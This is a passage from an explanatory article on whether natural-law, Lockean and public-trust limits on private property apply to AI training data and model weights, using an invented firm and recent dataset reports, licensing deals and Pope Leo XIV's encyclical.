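# Limits on Private Property Applied to AI Training Data and Model Weights

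## What can be owned in an AI model

A limit on private property is a rule or principle, such as a zoning law, that restricts what a person or firm may own or how far an owner may exclude others. Whether such limits should apply to artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer question. Companies train AI models on text, images and records that millions of other people made, and many companies keep the finished models private. Arguments against that kind of ownership draw on three older traditions. Natural law, a tradition of moral philosophy, holds that the world's goods exist for everyone and that private property is secondary to that purpose. The English philosopher John Locke argued that taking something as private property is just only if it meets certain conditions, known as provisos. Under a legal rule called the public trust doctrine, the state holds certain resources for the public and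 may not hand them over to private control.

The people who developed these limits on private property were thinking of fields, rivers and harbours. An AI model is a file of numbers produced in a long series of steps, with different people contributing at each.

### From web page to product

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds the file containing them can run the model. Developers often keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the weights, data and code of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data remained after each processing step.

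Most people who wrote the text used to train AI models did not have AI in mind. Someone writes a recipe or answers a question on a forum, and a website publishes it. Crawlers, programs that follow links and copy the pages they reach, then collect it. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of these crawls in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies, and removing these and the near-copies left 9.7 billion.

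The team then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, and trained many small test models on different blends to find the best one. This gave science and software pages a larger share. The team included the best pages up to seven times and left out the worst. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about three quarters of them from the web and most of the rest from academic papers and code. Roughly one crawled document in eighty was kept. The dataset therefore contains both the contributors' writing and the compilers' selection, and any argument based on labour must account for both.

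Training turns the dataset into weights. The model, whose weights start out more or less random, receives a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. No single weight corresponds to a single page, so removing one document's influence afterwards is difficult, as ITIF, a think tank that argues for permissive rules on training, acknowledges in *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*. Some text can still be recovered from the weights, though. The New York Times alleges in its suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT can reproduce whole sections of its articles.

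Commercial developers follow much the same sequence. The AI company Reflection, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), started with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. From these it obtained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, repeated some of them to make 23.8 trillion, and trained a model with 501.3 billion weights. Reflection then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and the training program rewarded success.

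Public writing is thus only part of what goes into a model. In a later stage of Olmo's training, more than half of the text was synthetic, meaning written by other models. Some of that synthetic text, however, consisted of questions and answers that the team had generated from Reddit posts and Wikipedia articles, so it still drew on public writing.

A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Reflection and the Allen Institute did, or keep them on its own servers and charge for access, often through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. Three providers account for roughly 88% of such use in production among US enterprises, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article by a Reflection employee, who has a stake in open weights.

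Suppose a firm called Fernhill trains a model on pages by 50 million contributors, keeps the weights private and earns $10 billion a year in revenue from selling access. The firm and its figures are invented.

### The works, the facts, the dataset and the weights

The people who wrote the pages in Fernhill's dataset hold the copyright in their individual works, unless they signed it over to an employer or publisher. Nobody owns the facts in those pages. People have certain rights over personal data about them but do not own it outright. Fernhill holds the compiled dataset in the sense that it has the only copy. It holds the weights in the same way, and trade-secret law and its own security protect them.

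*From co-generated data to generative AI* (Massey, Simperl and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no formal, all-encompassing property right in data. Many legal systems instead give people rights against whoever holds their personal data: to see it, correct it, move it elsewhere or have it deleted. The paper uses the term "co-generated data" for data that people other than the holder helped to produce, and ordinary web pages contain a lot of it. For example, when a patient posts a review of her doctor, she has the copyright in her sentences, the doctor may have privacy rights over what they reveal about him, the review site has a licence through its terms of service, and Fernhill has a copy.

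Owning the collection does not mean owning the works in it, just as the editor of an anthology does not own the poems. Whether Fernhill needed the poets' permission is a separate question that courts have not authoritatively settled, as the AI company Anthropic told investors in a filing excerpted in the blog post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

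### Ownership as a set of rights

Lawyers and philosophers tend to divide ownership into separate entitlements, while everyday speech treats it as all or nothing. In 1913 the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld broke entitlements down into simple relations between people, four of which matter most for property. Fernhill has a liberty to run its model, since it owes nobody a duty not to. It has a claim against outsiders that they not break in and copy the file. It has a power to change other people's legal position by licensing the model to them. It also has an immunity, because outsiders cannot cancel any of these entitlements by their own decision. On this account, Fernhill's property consists of many relations with other people concerning the file.

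In 1961 the jurist A. M. Honoré drew up a longer list of eleven "standard incidents" of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* reproduces. They include the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it (decide who else may use it and how), take the income from it, consume or destroy it, and transfer it. Most of these apply easily to the weights. Fernhill can run the model, set terms for its customers, keep the fees, delete the file or sell it to a competitor.

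A person can hold some of these rights without the others. A tenant has the use of a flat and can keep strangers out, while the landlord collects the rent. The owner of a historic building may run it as a shop or a hotel but may not knock it down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes a recent example in AI. A single share of Class F stock, which the company's co-founders hold through a separate entity, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry the same economic rights as ordinary shares and generally no vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board through another class. These are rights in the company, not directly in the weights of its Claude models, but the company controls the weights,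 and its founders have deliberately separated control of the company from income.

Philosophers disagree about how far ownership can be split into separate rights. On the bundle theory, "property" is just a name for whatever set of rights the law grants, and a legislature can add or remove any of them. Critics reply that ownership has a core, which many of them take to be the right to exclude others from using a thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) explains that others put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for a resource.

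If exclusion is the core of ownership, a law forcing Fernhill to publish the weights would end its ownership of them, while a tax on its fees would not. If agenda-setting is the core, letting outsiders inspect the weights would take away little of that ownership, but a public vote on what the model may do would take away a lot. A bundle theorist would not treat any of these measures as a special threat to ownership and would ask only whether each was a good law.

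### Things that many people can use at once

A loaf of bread is rival because if one person eats it, nobody else can. A recipe is nonrival, since any number of cooks can follow it without using it up. Texts, facts and model weights are also nonrival, which removes one of the standard reasons for private property. Private ownership can prevent overuse of a shared resource, such as a pasture ruined by too many animals, but texts, facts and weights aren't depleted by use.

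Owners can still restrict access to nonrival goods. Websites can put up paywalls, and Fernhill can keep its file on a locked server. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, add that data can become rival in practice. For example, a test for AI models is worth less once its answers have leaked into training data. Goods tied to the data, such as website visits, are often rival too. Fernhill's copying leaves a contributor's page intact, but a reader who gets the answer from Fernhill's model may never visit it. Using model weights also depends on a rival good. At one byte per number, Beam's weights would fit in about 500 gigabytes and anyone could copy them, but running them takes expensive chips, and two people cannot use the same chip at the same time.

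A commons is different from the public domain, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A commons is a resource that a community uses and maintains without any one private owner, such as village grazing land in the past or Wikipedia today, where volunteers write the articles and enforce the rules. The public domain consists of works and facts that anyone can use without copyright restrictions, such as the novels of Jane Austen or the boiling point of water, and it needs no community to maintain it. Neither term covers everything on the public web. ITIF describes the public web as a kind of digital commons, which is a fair description of how people use it, but most of its pages have owners, and a blog post that anyone can read is still under copyright.

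### What people might claim from Fernhill

People who object to Fernhill's position may make several claims, the mildest of which is a right to refuse, or at least to be asked for consent. A website can state a refusal in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The Allen Institute's crawler for academic papers obeyed those files. ITIF describes compliance with such signals as voluntary in the United States and mandatory in the European Union. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) write in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* that technology firms have at times ignored such signals or disguised where their crawlers came from. A refusal that arrives before the crawl can keep a page out of the dataset, while one that arrives after training can get the page deleted from the dataset but leave its influence in the weights.

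A claim to access is a claim to use the data or the model. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who work for the advocacy groups Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, object that large firms are using exclusive agreements to keep data from others. Access to Fernhill's weights could mean anything from a cheap public API to a copy of the file.

Others want a share of the income. A market for training data already exists, but it mostly pays intermediaries. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, 7 paid the people who had made the material. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for $60 million a year, and the users get none of it. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title and split the money evenly with the authors, and journalists at Le Monde have a 25% share of the paper's deal because their unions had leverage. Open Future, a European policy group, argues in *Sharing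 the Value of AI training* (2026) that individual licensing cannot cover most of the content in training data, and it proposes collective payment instead.

The most demanding claim is to a say in what the model may do, who may use it, and when to change or retire it. Anthropic's trust shows that people with no money at stake can hold such power over an AI company, but Anthropic has no class of stock for the people whose writing went into its models.

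Each of these claims can come from an individual author or from the public as a body. An author's claim rests on a particular work that she can prove is hers, and she can sell or waive the claim. The public's claim has to rest on something that no individual made or could sign away, perhaps the language itself and the accumulated knowledge in the pages, or perhaps the model's effects on everyone's life. The claimants would include people who never wrote anything online and children born after the training run. Massey and colleagues find that rights for communities and collectives are among the largest gaps in current law, so the public's claim has much less legal support than an author's.

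In Fernhill's invented accounts, revenue comes to $200 a year per contributor. If Fernhill had to pay out a tenth of its revenue, or $1 billion, each contributor would receive $20. If the same sum went to a public of 500 million people, each would receive $2, and most of them would have contributed nothing to the dataset. A contributor who had refused to take part would have reason to reject either payment, because she had not asked for money.

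The claims also conflict with one another. When authors withdraw their pages, the public has less to read, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir report that online information has already become measurably less open. Open Future sees the same conflict in European copyright policy, where stricter opt-out rules make data harder for developers to obtain and broader exceptions leave rightholders without payment.

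## Natural law: private property subordinate to common use

An author can ask Fernhill for payment because she wrote some of its training data. People who wrote none of it need another basis for their claims, and natural law offers one. Writers in this tradition hold that people can discover by reason moral rules that bind everyone, whether or not a government has enacted them. The Christian writers among them believed that God gave the earth to everyone, so they had to explain how one person could justly keep a piece of it. They accepted private property but attached conditions to it.

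### Aquinas on holding and using

The thirteenth-century friar Thomas Aquinas discusses property in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition 1947) because explaining why theft is wrong requires explaining how a thing can belong to one person. He distinguishes the power to acquire things and decide how to distribute them, which a person may hold privately, from the power to use them. An owner must treat his things as common when using them, by which Aquinas means that he must be ready to share them with people in need.

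Aquinas gives three practical reasons for private holding. People take more care of what is their own and leave common work to someone else, as happens in a house with too many servants. Affairs are more orderly when each person looks after particular things. People also quarrel less when each has his own. None of these reasons depends on what the owner deserves, so they apply equally to a man who inherited his field and one who cleared it.

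Aquinas limits the use of property by ranking natural law above human law. People divided the world's goods among owners by agreement, and he regards that division as an addition that human reason made to natural law. The division cannot cancel the purpose of the goods, which is to meet human needs, so whatever a person has in superabundance belongs by natural law to the support of the poor. Ordinarily the owner chooses whom to help, because many people are in need and the same goods cannot relieve them all.

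The owner's discretion ends in an emergency. If someone's need is obvious and urgent and nothing else will meet it, she may take what she needs, openly or secretly, for herself or for a neighbour. Aquinas says that this is not properly theft, because the need makes the thing hers.

Basil, a fourth-century bishop, had likened the rich to a man who gets to the theatre early and keeps everyone else out. Aquinas replies that arriving early is not wrong and may even prepare the way for others. The man does wrong only if he stops them from coming in. In the same way, a rich man may be the first to take something common if he gives others a share, but he sins if he excludes them "indiscriminately".

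Fernhill crawled the web early, but it left every page in place so that others could crawl it too. By the theatre test, the copying alone excludes nobody. An exclusive deal with a forum that keeps out all other crawlers seems much closer to the case of the man who arrives early at the theatre and blocks the door.

Aquinas's reasons for private holding apply only in part to the weights. Someone has to raise the money for a training run, choose the data and see the work through, and a firm that will own the result probably takes more care over it. That supports private control while the model is being made. Once trained, the weights need much less tending than a field does. Anyone with a copy could run or alter it without disturbing the other copies, so common use would cause little of the confusion and quarrelling that worried Aquinas. He left distribution to the owner because the same goods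 cannot relieve everyone in need, but that reason weakens when one set of weights can serve everyone who has a copy and the chips to run it. Computing time is still scarce, so someone has to decide who gets it, and Aquinas would leave that decision to Fernhill as steward.

Very few people need an AI model in Aquinas's strict sense. A nurse in a remote clinic would, for example, if her patient had swallowed an unfamiliar poison, no doctor was in reach, and a colleague's paid Fernhill account was open on the desk. By Aquinas's reasoning, she would not commit theft if she used the account without asking. The same reasoning would not cover a competitor who copied the weights to sell a cheaper service, or a student who wanted a better tutor. A poor student may have a moral claim on Fernhill's surplus, but he is not entitled to enforce it by taking access without permission.

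### Grotius and the neighbour's flame

In *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argues that property developed gradually. People at first took what they needed from a common stock. As families and herds multiplied, they divided things up, either by express agreement or by tacitly accepting that whoever occupied a thing first could keep it. Since property began with an agreement, Grotius reasons that the people who made it would have intended to depart as little as possible from the earlier equality, and so some of the old common rights survive.

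Some things, such as the sea, were never divided into private property. The sea is so large that every nation can sail and fish on it without getting in another's way, so the usual reason for dividing things does not apply. Grotius adds that a person can occupy only what has fixed bounds, so a pond confined by its banks can have an owner but the ocean cannot. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf took up the same theme later in the century, and one section heading in his *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* calls it vain "to appropriate things inexhaustible in their Use".

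Published facts are like the sea in that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can fence them in. Model weights are also nonrival, but a locked server can enclose them as banks enclose a pond. Modern fleets can empty a fishing ground, so Grotius was wrong to think the sea could not be exhausted. The web may be depleted in a similar way, because fewer people may write new pages once models have taken their visitors.

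Property also gives way to extreme necessity. When food runs short on a voyage, everyone's provisions go into a common store, and neighbours may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Grotius restricts this right more than Aquinas does. The person in need must first try everything else, including an appeal to a magistrate or to the owner. Grotius notes that Plato let a man draw from his neighbour's well only after digging on his own land. The right lapses if the owner is in equal need. The taker must also return the thing or its value when he can, because his permission to use it ends with the emergency.

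The nurse would therefore have to ask Fernhill first, if there was time, and pay the fee later. By the same reasoning, a government facing a wave of attacks on hospital computers might take over some of Fernhill's computing capacity to look for software flaws, then return it with compensation. Necessity could hardly justify publishing the weights, because nobody could recall them once strangers had copied them.

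Grotius describes another surviving right, the right of innocent use, which requires no emergency. It lets a person use another's property without loss to the owner. He cites the Roman philosopher Seneca, who thought it no favour to let someone light his fire from your flame, and Plutarch, who thought it wicked to destroy leftover food or to block a spring after drinking from it. A ruler may own a river and everything it produces, but anyone may still drink from it.

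Copying a web page looks a lot like lighting a fire from a neighbour's, because the owner still has the original. But an author who sells advertising on her site loses income if Fernhill's model draws away her visitors. Copying is easier to justify when she earns nothing from visits, or when hardly anyone would have visited.

Running the model for other people costs Fernhill money, because each answer takes electricity and time on a chip. If an answer costs half a cent, a million free answers a day would cost $5,000, or about $1.8 million a year. That is less than 0.02 per cent of Fernhill's revenue, but it means a claim to free answers has to rest on need and Fernhill's surplus, not on the benefit being costless. Grotius also recognised a general right to buy things necessary for life at a reasonable price. That is closer to what a customer could ask of Fernhill, if a model ever becomes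 necessary in that sense.

A copy of the weights is a harder case. Making one costs almost nothing and leaves Fernhill's own file intact, but Fernhill would lose customers. If a lost sale counts as harm, innocent use never covers anything an owner could charge for, yet Grotius leaves drinking water free even though a river's owner could charge for it. If a lost sale doesn't count, the right extends to every film and novel as well as every model, which would alarm the authors whose work is in Fernhill's dataset as much as Fernhill. Grotius's examples don't settle the question, because the river's owner did not make the water and Seneca's neighbour did not sell fire for a living.

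### Is the public web owned by nobody or by everybody?

How much anyone may take from a common stock also depends on what "common" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pufendorf's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that Pufendorf treated property as a relation among people, so that Adam, alone in the world, owned nothing. Pufendorf distinguished a negative community, in which things belong to nobody and are open to anyone, from a positive community, in which several people own a thing together, much as one person owns a private thing. The libertarian writer George H. Smith points out in an essay on Locke that private property is fairly easy to justify if the world began as a negative community. If it began as a positive one, a person who wanted to take something for himself needed the consent of every co-owner.

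Pufendorf thought that, even in a negative community, the first taker owned something only if other people had agreed, expressly or tacitly, to respect his claim to it. The usual convention protected only what he could use and defend.

The public web contains both kinds of community, along with many private pages that belong to neither. The public domain is a negative community. Wikipedia, which its volunteers run together, comes closer to a positive one, although its licence lets outsiders reuse the text on certain conditions.

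Fernhill's model depends less on any single page than on patterns across millions of pages, such as which words tend to follow which, or how people explain a recipe. No single author made these patterns. If they form a positive community, Fernhill needed the consent of all 50 million contributors, and one forum user could have vetoed the model. Pomona College's *Property background* (2016) reprints a passage in which the seventeenth-century English royalist Robert Filmer raised this difficulty against Grotius. Filmer argued that the division of the world would have been unjust if a single man had dissented, and he saw no reason why later generations could not take back their natural rights whenever they chose. Such a veto would stop nonprofit models as well as Fernhill's. Anyone who favours joint ownership of data therefore needs a body that can consent for everybody, and a reason why its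 decisions bind the people who object.

Tacit consent to AI training is hard to establish. People who post in public accept that strangers will read them, and a site owner who leaves robots.txt open has arguably permitted crawling. But forum contributors do not control that file.

Negative community seems to describe the patterns better. Millions of people made the English language without becoming its joint owners, and a lexicographer who studies how they speak does not need their permission. She can own the dictionary she writes, but she cannot stop a rival from studying the same speakers. Similarly, if Fernhill drew on a stock open to everyone, it may keep its file but has no ground for closing the stock to others. The public gets no share in the file merely because the stock was common, and has to rely on need or innocent use.

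### What Leo XIV says about data and algorithms

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), a letter setting out Church teaching, puts more weight on the shared origin of data. In paragraph 65 Leo restates the universal destination of goods, the doctrine that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family and that everyone has a right to use them. He adds that it now covers "immaterial and cultural goods." In paragraph 66 he affirms a right to private property but makes it "always subordinate" to that destination. He describes property as a way of protecting and managing goods so that they better serve the common good, which is close to Aquinas's idea of the owner as steward.

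In paragraph 67, Leo lists the new goods that he thinks are meant for everyone: patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. When these stay in the hands of a few "without adequate forms of sharing and access", he writes, the imbalance contradicts the universal destination of goods. He does not mention model weights, although "algorithms" and "infrastructure" presumably cover them. In this passage he condemns concentration without sharing, so a company can hold these goods privately and still comply if it shares them adequately.

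He returns to data in paragraph 108, saying that it is "the product of many contributors", that its ownership cannot stay solely in private hands, and that people should "think creatively" about managing it as a common or shared good. In paragraph 109 he says that the universal destination of goods means finding ways to give everyone access to the technologies and to the education needed to use them. He adds that justice requires asking who can train these models and who merely has to live with them. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse calls the extension of the doctrine to digital resources one of the most striking moves in the encyclical.

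The claim of Aquinas's hungry man ends once he has bread. Leo is also concerned about power. He warns in paragraph 107 that, unless something prevents it, whoever controls AI will impose their own moral vision through it. In paragraph 71 he asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to challenge decisions. Fernhill could give the student a free account and still leave him with no say over what the model does. Under Aquinas's argument the student would then have little to complain about, but under Leo's he could still object to having no say.

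Leo does not specify who must share what or how, which leaves open whether Fernhill should publish its weights, sell access at cost, pay its contributors or do something else. He also sets no standard for "adequate" sharing. He makes states and transnational institutions responsible for ensuring fair rules but does not divide the work between them. Because the doctrine is meant to benefit all of humanity, cash payments would be small. The $1 billion that would pay each of Fernhill's contributors $20 comes to about 12 cents each for eight billion people, so the doctrine probably supports access or public services more than dividends.

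Readers have filled the gap with their own proposals. In *Pope Leo*, an essay for the magazine he edits, Nathan Gardels finds support in the encyclical for universal basic capital, a policy of giving everyone an ownership stake in the economy. Leo writes that growth should include everyone from the outset, and he mentions taxation, social protection and industrial policy as ways to correct concentrations of wealth. But "universal basic capital" is Gardels's term, and his organisation had promoted the idea at the Vatican the previous October.

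### For or against intellectual property?

Commentators disagree about what the passage means for patents and copyrights. The Manila Bulletin column *Magnifica Humanitas Pope Leo XIV delivers a timely message of faith* (2026) reads it as a challenge to the scope of the capitalist model, including patents and algorithms. *Pope Leo, open source tech champion?*, from the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, calls it "too far of a leap" to read the passage as opposing intellectual property. It argues that access to a technology matters, not ownership, and that the market is already delivering what Leo wants because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free and anyone can download open models.

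The group has a point about ownership, since Leo calls patents and algorithms "forms of property" and puts the same limit on them as on other property. Its case on access is weaker, because companies can withdraw a free app or start charging for it, and the largest open models need chips that few households own. Leo is also concerned with who can train models, and a free chatbot doesn't help someone who wants to train one.

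Other critics think Leo XIV gives private property too little weight. *The Pope's Encyclical*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, says that Leo XIII carefully defended private property in *Rerum Novarum*, his 1891 encyclical on workers, and that Leo XIV omits this defence even though much of the American economy depends on intellectual property. This overlooks paragraph 66 of the new encyclical, which explicitly affirms the right. The criticism is partly fair, though, because Leo XIV says much more about the limits on property than about why the right matters, and an owner cannot tell from the text where her obligations end. In *Propiedad o Babel*, published in the Guatemalan outlet República, Orellana (2026) praises the Church as a strong defender of private property and argues that property does not cut the poor off from the earth's goods. That argument supports having more owners,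 which fits poorly with an AI market in which a few firms hold the strongest models.

### Made things, faith and incentives

The older writers mostly discuss things that nobody made, such as land, seas and wild animals, whereas Fernhill's engineers made the weights at great expense. This difference seriously weakens any argument that treats weights like the sea. It weakens Aquinas's argument less, because he quotes the fourth-century bishop Ambrose on the hungry man's bread, the naked man's cloak and the rich man's buried money, most of them products of somebody's work. Leo XIV's observation that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them, by setting up a framework within which the system grows, does little to weaken Fernhill's claim, since a farmer who cultivates wheat still has a strong claim to it. Locke's theory centres on how strong a claim work creates and whose work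 counts.

A reader who does not believe that God gave the earth to humanity may see no reason to accept the rest of the natural law tradition, but parts of it do not need that premise. Grotius's case for necessity rests on what people would have agreed to when they set up property, and an atheist can accept that nobody would have agreed to starve beside a full granary. Pufendorf derived the content of natural law from observation, mainly of how weak people are alone and how much they depend on cooperation. He still held that the law binds because God commands it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his secular followers found they could use the theory without worrying much about that part. A secular version supports fewer limits on property. It supports emergency use easily, and perhaps innocent use, but it would need a further argument to show that data and algorithms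 are meant for everyone.

Some believers accept natural law theology but reject the conclusion that private property is subordinate to common use. The Libertarian Catholic, a blog, reads natural law as a source of negative rights, meaning freedoms from coercion, which never entitle anyone to things that others must provide. Aquinas's emergency rule might be compatible with this reading as a limit on what owners may punish, but his statement that surplus is due to the poor would not be, so the blog's version of natural law is much narrower than his.

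The practical objection is that sharing weakens the incentive to build. The National reported that Adam Thierer, of the think tank R Street, complained that Leo had neglected the role of innovation in improving the world. Aquinas would recognise the concern, since his first reason for private holding is that people neglect common things. But his duty to share applies to superabundance, which leaves an owner enough to cover his costs and keep working. A rule could likewise let Fernhill recover the expense of a model before it had to share anything. Reflection and the Allen Institute have published their weights without any such rule, so some developers will build models without keeping the weights to themselves, though not necessarily all of them.

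Any rule also needs someone to enforce it. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, asked how the public could stop governments with broad power over AI from using it to censor and surveil their citizens. This risk is a reason to prefer mechanisms that give the state little control over the model, such as a low price for people who cannot afford the full one, over mechanisms that put officials in charge of it. Compulsory publication would also give officials little control, but it fits Aquinas less well where a company would not have trained the model without the prospect of exclusive sales.

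## Who has a labour claim to data and models

Grotius traced private property to an agreement, and Filmer replied that a single dissenter could have blocked it. Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), tried to do without the agreement. A person can come to own part of a shared world, he argued, by working on it. His argument, in chapter 5, has six steps:

1. The earth and everything it produces by itself belong to mankind in common.
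2. Natural things are no use to a particular person until some part of them becomes his.
3. Each person owns himself, and therefore owns his labour.
4. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes his labour with it.
5. Nobody else has a right to what that labour has joined, at least where "enough and as good" remains for others.
6. The thing is therefore his property, and he did not need anyone's consent.

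Locke argues that a man owns the acorns under an oak as soon as he gathers them, because if gathering did not make them his, boiling or eating them could not either. He also holds that a deer belongs to the hunter who kills it, and that the water in a pitcher belongs to whoever drew it from the fountain.

### Other people's work

A crawler collects web pages much as Locke's man collects acorns, except that the pages are already the product of someone's labour. Locke says that a man who has good land free to him but meddles with a field his neighbour has improved wants "the benefit of another's Pains", to which he has no right.

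Locke also distinguished the wild from the English commons of his own day. The law kept those commons open to a particular parish or country, so nobody could fence one off without the other commoners' consent. A commoner could still keep the grass his horse ate and the ore he dug there. Wikipedia's licence similarly lets Fernhill take copies but gives it no right to shut other readers out.

Some of what training data contains is closer to wild nature. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) lists the raw materials of creative work, including language, concepts, stories, mathematics and anything in the public domain, and says that no one person can claim the language or the ideas. In *Theories of Intellectual Property*, the legal scholar William Fisher likewise writes that facts and concepts seem to be common to everyone. Locke's first premise therefore applies to the English language but not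 to a cookery blog written in English.

### Authors and the charge of theft

An author can argue from premises 3 and 4 that her page is hers, because she owns her labour and mixed it with words and ideas that belonged to nobody in particular. Goetze applies this reasoning to artists and accuses the developers of image generators of stealing artists' labour. Goetze compares the developers to a baker who steals a farmer's wheat and so cannot claim the cake, however hard he works on it. Goetze sets aside two other meanings of theft, because the developers took no physical artworks, and generators produce near-copies of training images too rarely to explain the general complaint. Goetze extends the charge to ChatGPT and other systems whose developers used text without permission.

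Copying an author's page, unlike taking a farmer's wheat, leaves the owner with the original. Goetze accepts this and defines theft more broadly, as using a thing without the consent of the person who has a claim to it. On that definition, painters would steal constantly, since they study and imitate each other without asking. Goetze answers that people share work with expectations about how it will be used. An artist who posts a drawing expects other artists to learn from it, but until recently had no reason to expect that a company would train a commercial image generator on it. Scale also matters, because a painter draws on a few works at a time, whereas a generator draws on millions or billions and can take commissions away from the people who made them. Several artists report less demand for their work, including Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist whose name Stable Diffusion users added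 to their prompts to get better fantasy scenes.

Locke's premises make a drawing the artist's property, but Goetze's case against training depends little on them. It rests mainly on broken expectations and on harm to artists who were already badly off. Most people who publish in 2026 probably know that crawlers collect public pages, so the argument from broken expectations applies much better to a blog post from 2010 than to one from this year.

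Other writers reply that learning from a work takes nothing from its author. In a 2025 essay, the blogger giovanh argues that anyone allowed to view a work may also learn from it, and that training is a form of analysis. Stable Diffusion's file is about four gigabytes and was derived from more than five billion images. That is less than one byte per image, so the file cannot contain copies of them all. Pictures that appear many times in the data, such as the *Mona Lisa*, can still come out nearly intact, which giovanh regards as a bug. Giovanh accepts that the argument does not cover companies that train on pirated books, because they had no right to view them. Giovanh also warns that a legal right to forbid learning would end up restricting human artists too, and sees no sound way to limit it to machines.

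*Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard 2026) looks for a way to do that, in response to the philosopher James McIntyre. McIntyre considered giving authors strong, patent-like rights that human learners could override by appeal to their freedom of thought, but that AI models could not, because they have no moral status. He doubted that authors really have such strong rights, and preferred to rely on website owners, who may ban crawlers just as a gallery may ban cameras. Bozenhard objects that creators often don't control the sites where their work appears and can't realistically leave them. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007.

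Bozenhard's own proposal starts from the fact that human creators have to answer for how they use each other's work. People can blame a plagiarist and praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer. Nobody can sensibly blame a model, so Bozenhard thinks a rule could restrict AI training but not human learning without being arbitrary. He admits he hasn't yet worked out what property right would follow. The proposal also seems to compare the wrong parties, since a model doesn't decide to train itself. Fernhill's engineers chose the pages and its directors approved the run, and they can all give reasons for what they did. Bozenhard worries that responsibility would then spread across too many people, but a company can answer as a whole for what its staff do, as it does when one of its products injures someone.

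Locke's phrase about another's pains doesn't settle the dispute, because taken literally it would make every reader who profits from a useful blog a trespasser. *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (Chatterjee 2022) quotes the legal scholar Wendy Gordon, who thinks Locke's rule protects a labourer only from someone who takes advantage of her work "injuriously". On Gordon's reading, as under Grotius's right of innocent use, an author's complaint depends on whether Fernhill's model leaves her worse off.

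### Fernhill's engineers and investors

Fernhill can appeal to the same premises as the authors. Its engineers created the weights through months of work on filtering, test models and the training run. The engineers don't own the result, because they sold their labour for wages. Locke took such arrangements for granted and counted the turf his servant cut as his own. Investors have no labour claim of their own. They paid for the wages and chips, so they can own only what the workers had a right to make.

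Fernhill's labour claim is weakest on the material the engineers used. The patterns they extracted may have belonged to nobody, but the pages containing them had owners, most of whom never made any agreement with Fernhill. If copying the pages was wrong, Fernhill is in the position of Goetze's baker. Even if it was innocent, the engineers' work has to be the kind that creates a title to the whole model.

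The American philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that mixing your labour with something is enough to make you its owner. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined someone pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea until it spreads evenly through the water. He does not come to own the sea, and he has wasted his juice. Authors and engineers could both be in his position. A blogger's thousand words are a tiny part of the trillions used in training, and the work of a few hundred engineers is small beside that of 50 million contributors.

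A defender of Locke can reply that tomato juice does nothing for the sea, whereas a farmer's work makes a field more useful. Locke relied heavily on improvement, estimating that labour accounts for nine tenths of the value of the earth's useful products, and for ninety-nine hundredths of most of them. But if improvement justifies ownership, perhaps the improver is entitled only to the value they added. The philosopher Edwin Hettinger raised this objection to intellectual property in 1989, since inventors and writers build on centuries of other people's thought. He compared the latest contributor to the last person needed to lift a car, who shouldn't get full credit for lifting it.

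Locke could ignore the raw materials' share of the value because nature supplied them, but Fernhill's came from people, who can claim a share. Locke held that the value of a loaf of bread included the labour of the baker, the thresher and the ploughman, and even of the men who trained the oxen and dug the iron. Those workers had presumably sold their work to the next person in the chain, but most of Fernhill's contributors had not.

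Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, thinks that Hettinger and Nozick both misread Locke by attributing to him the theory that physical labour creates economic value in proportion to its amount. If Mossoff is right, productive work may give a person title without anyone having to calculate shares. That would help Fernhill against Hettinger, but not against the authors, whose work was also productive.

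### Pricing the labour in the data

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) tried to put a price on the work of writing training data. For 64 large language models (LLMs) released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of hiring people to write each model's dataset from scratch, known as its replacement cost. They counted words and ignored quality. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At these rates a 2,000-word blog post costs about $4 and a novel about $150.

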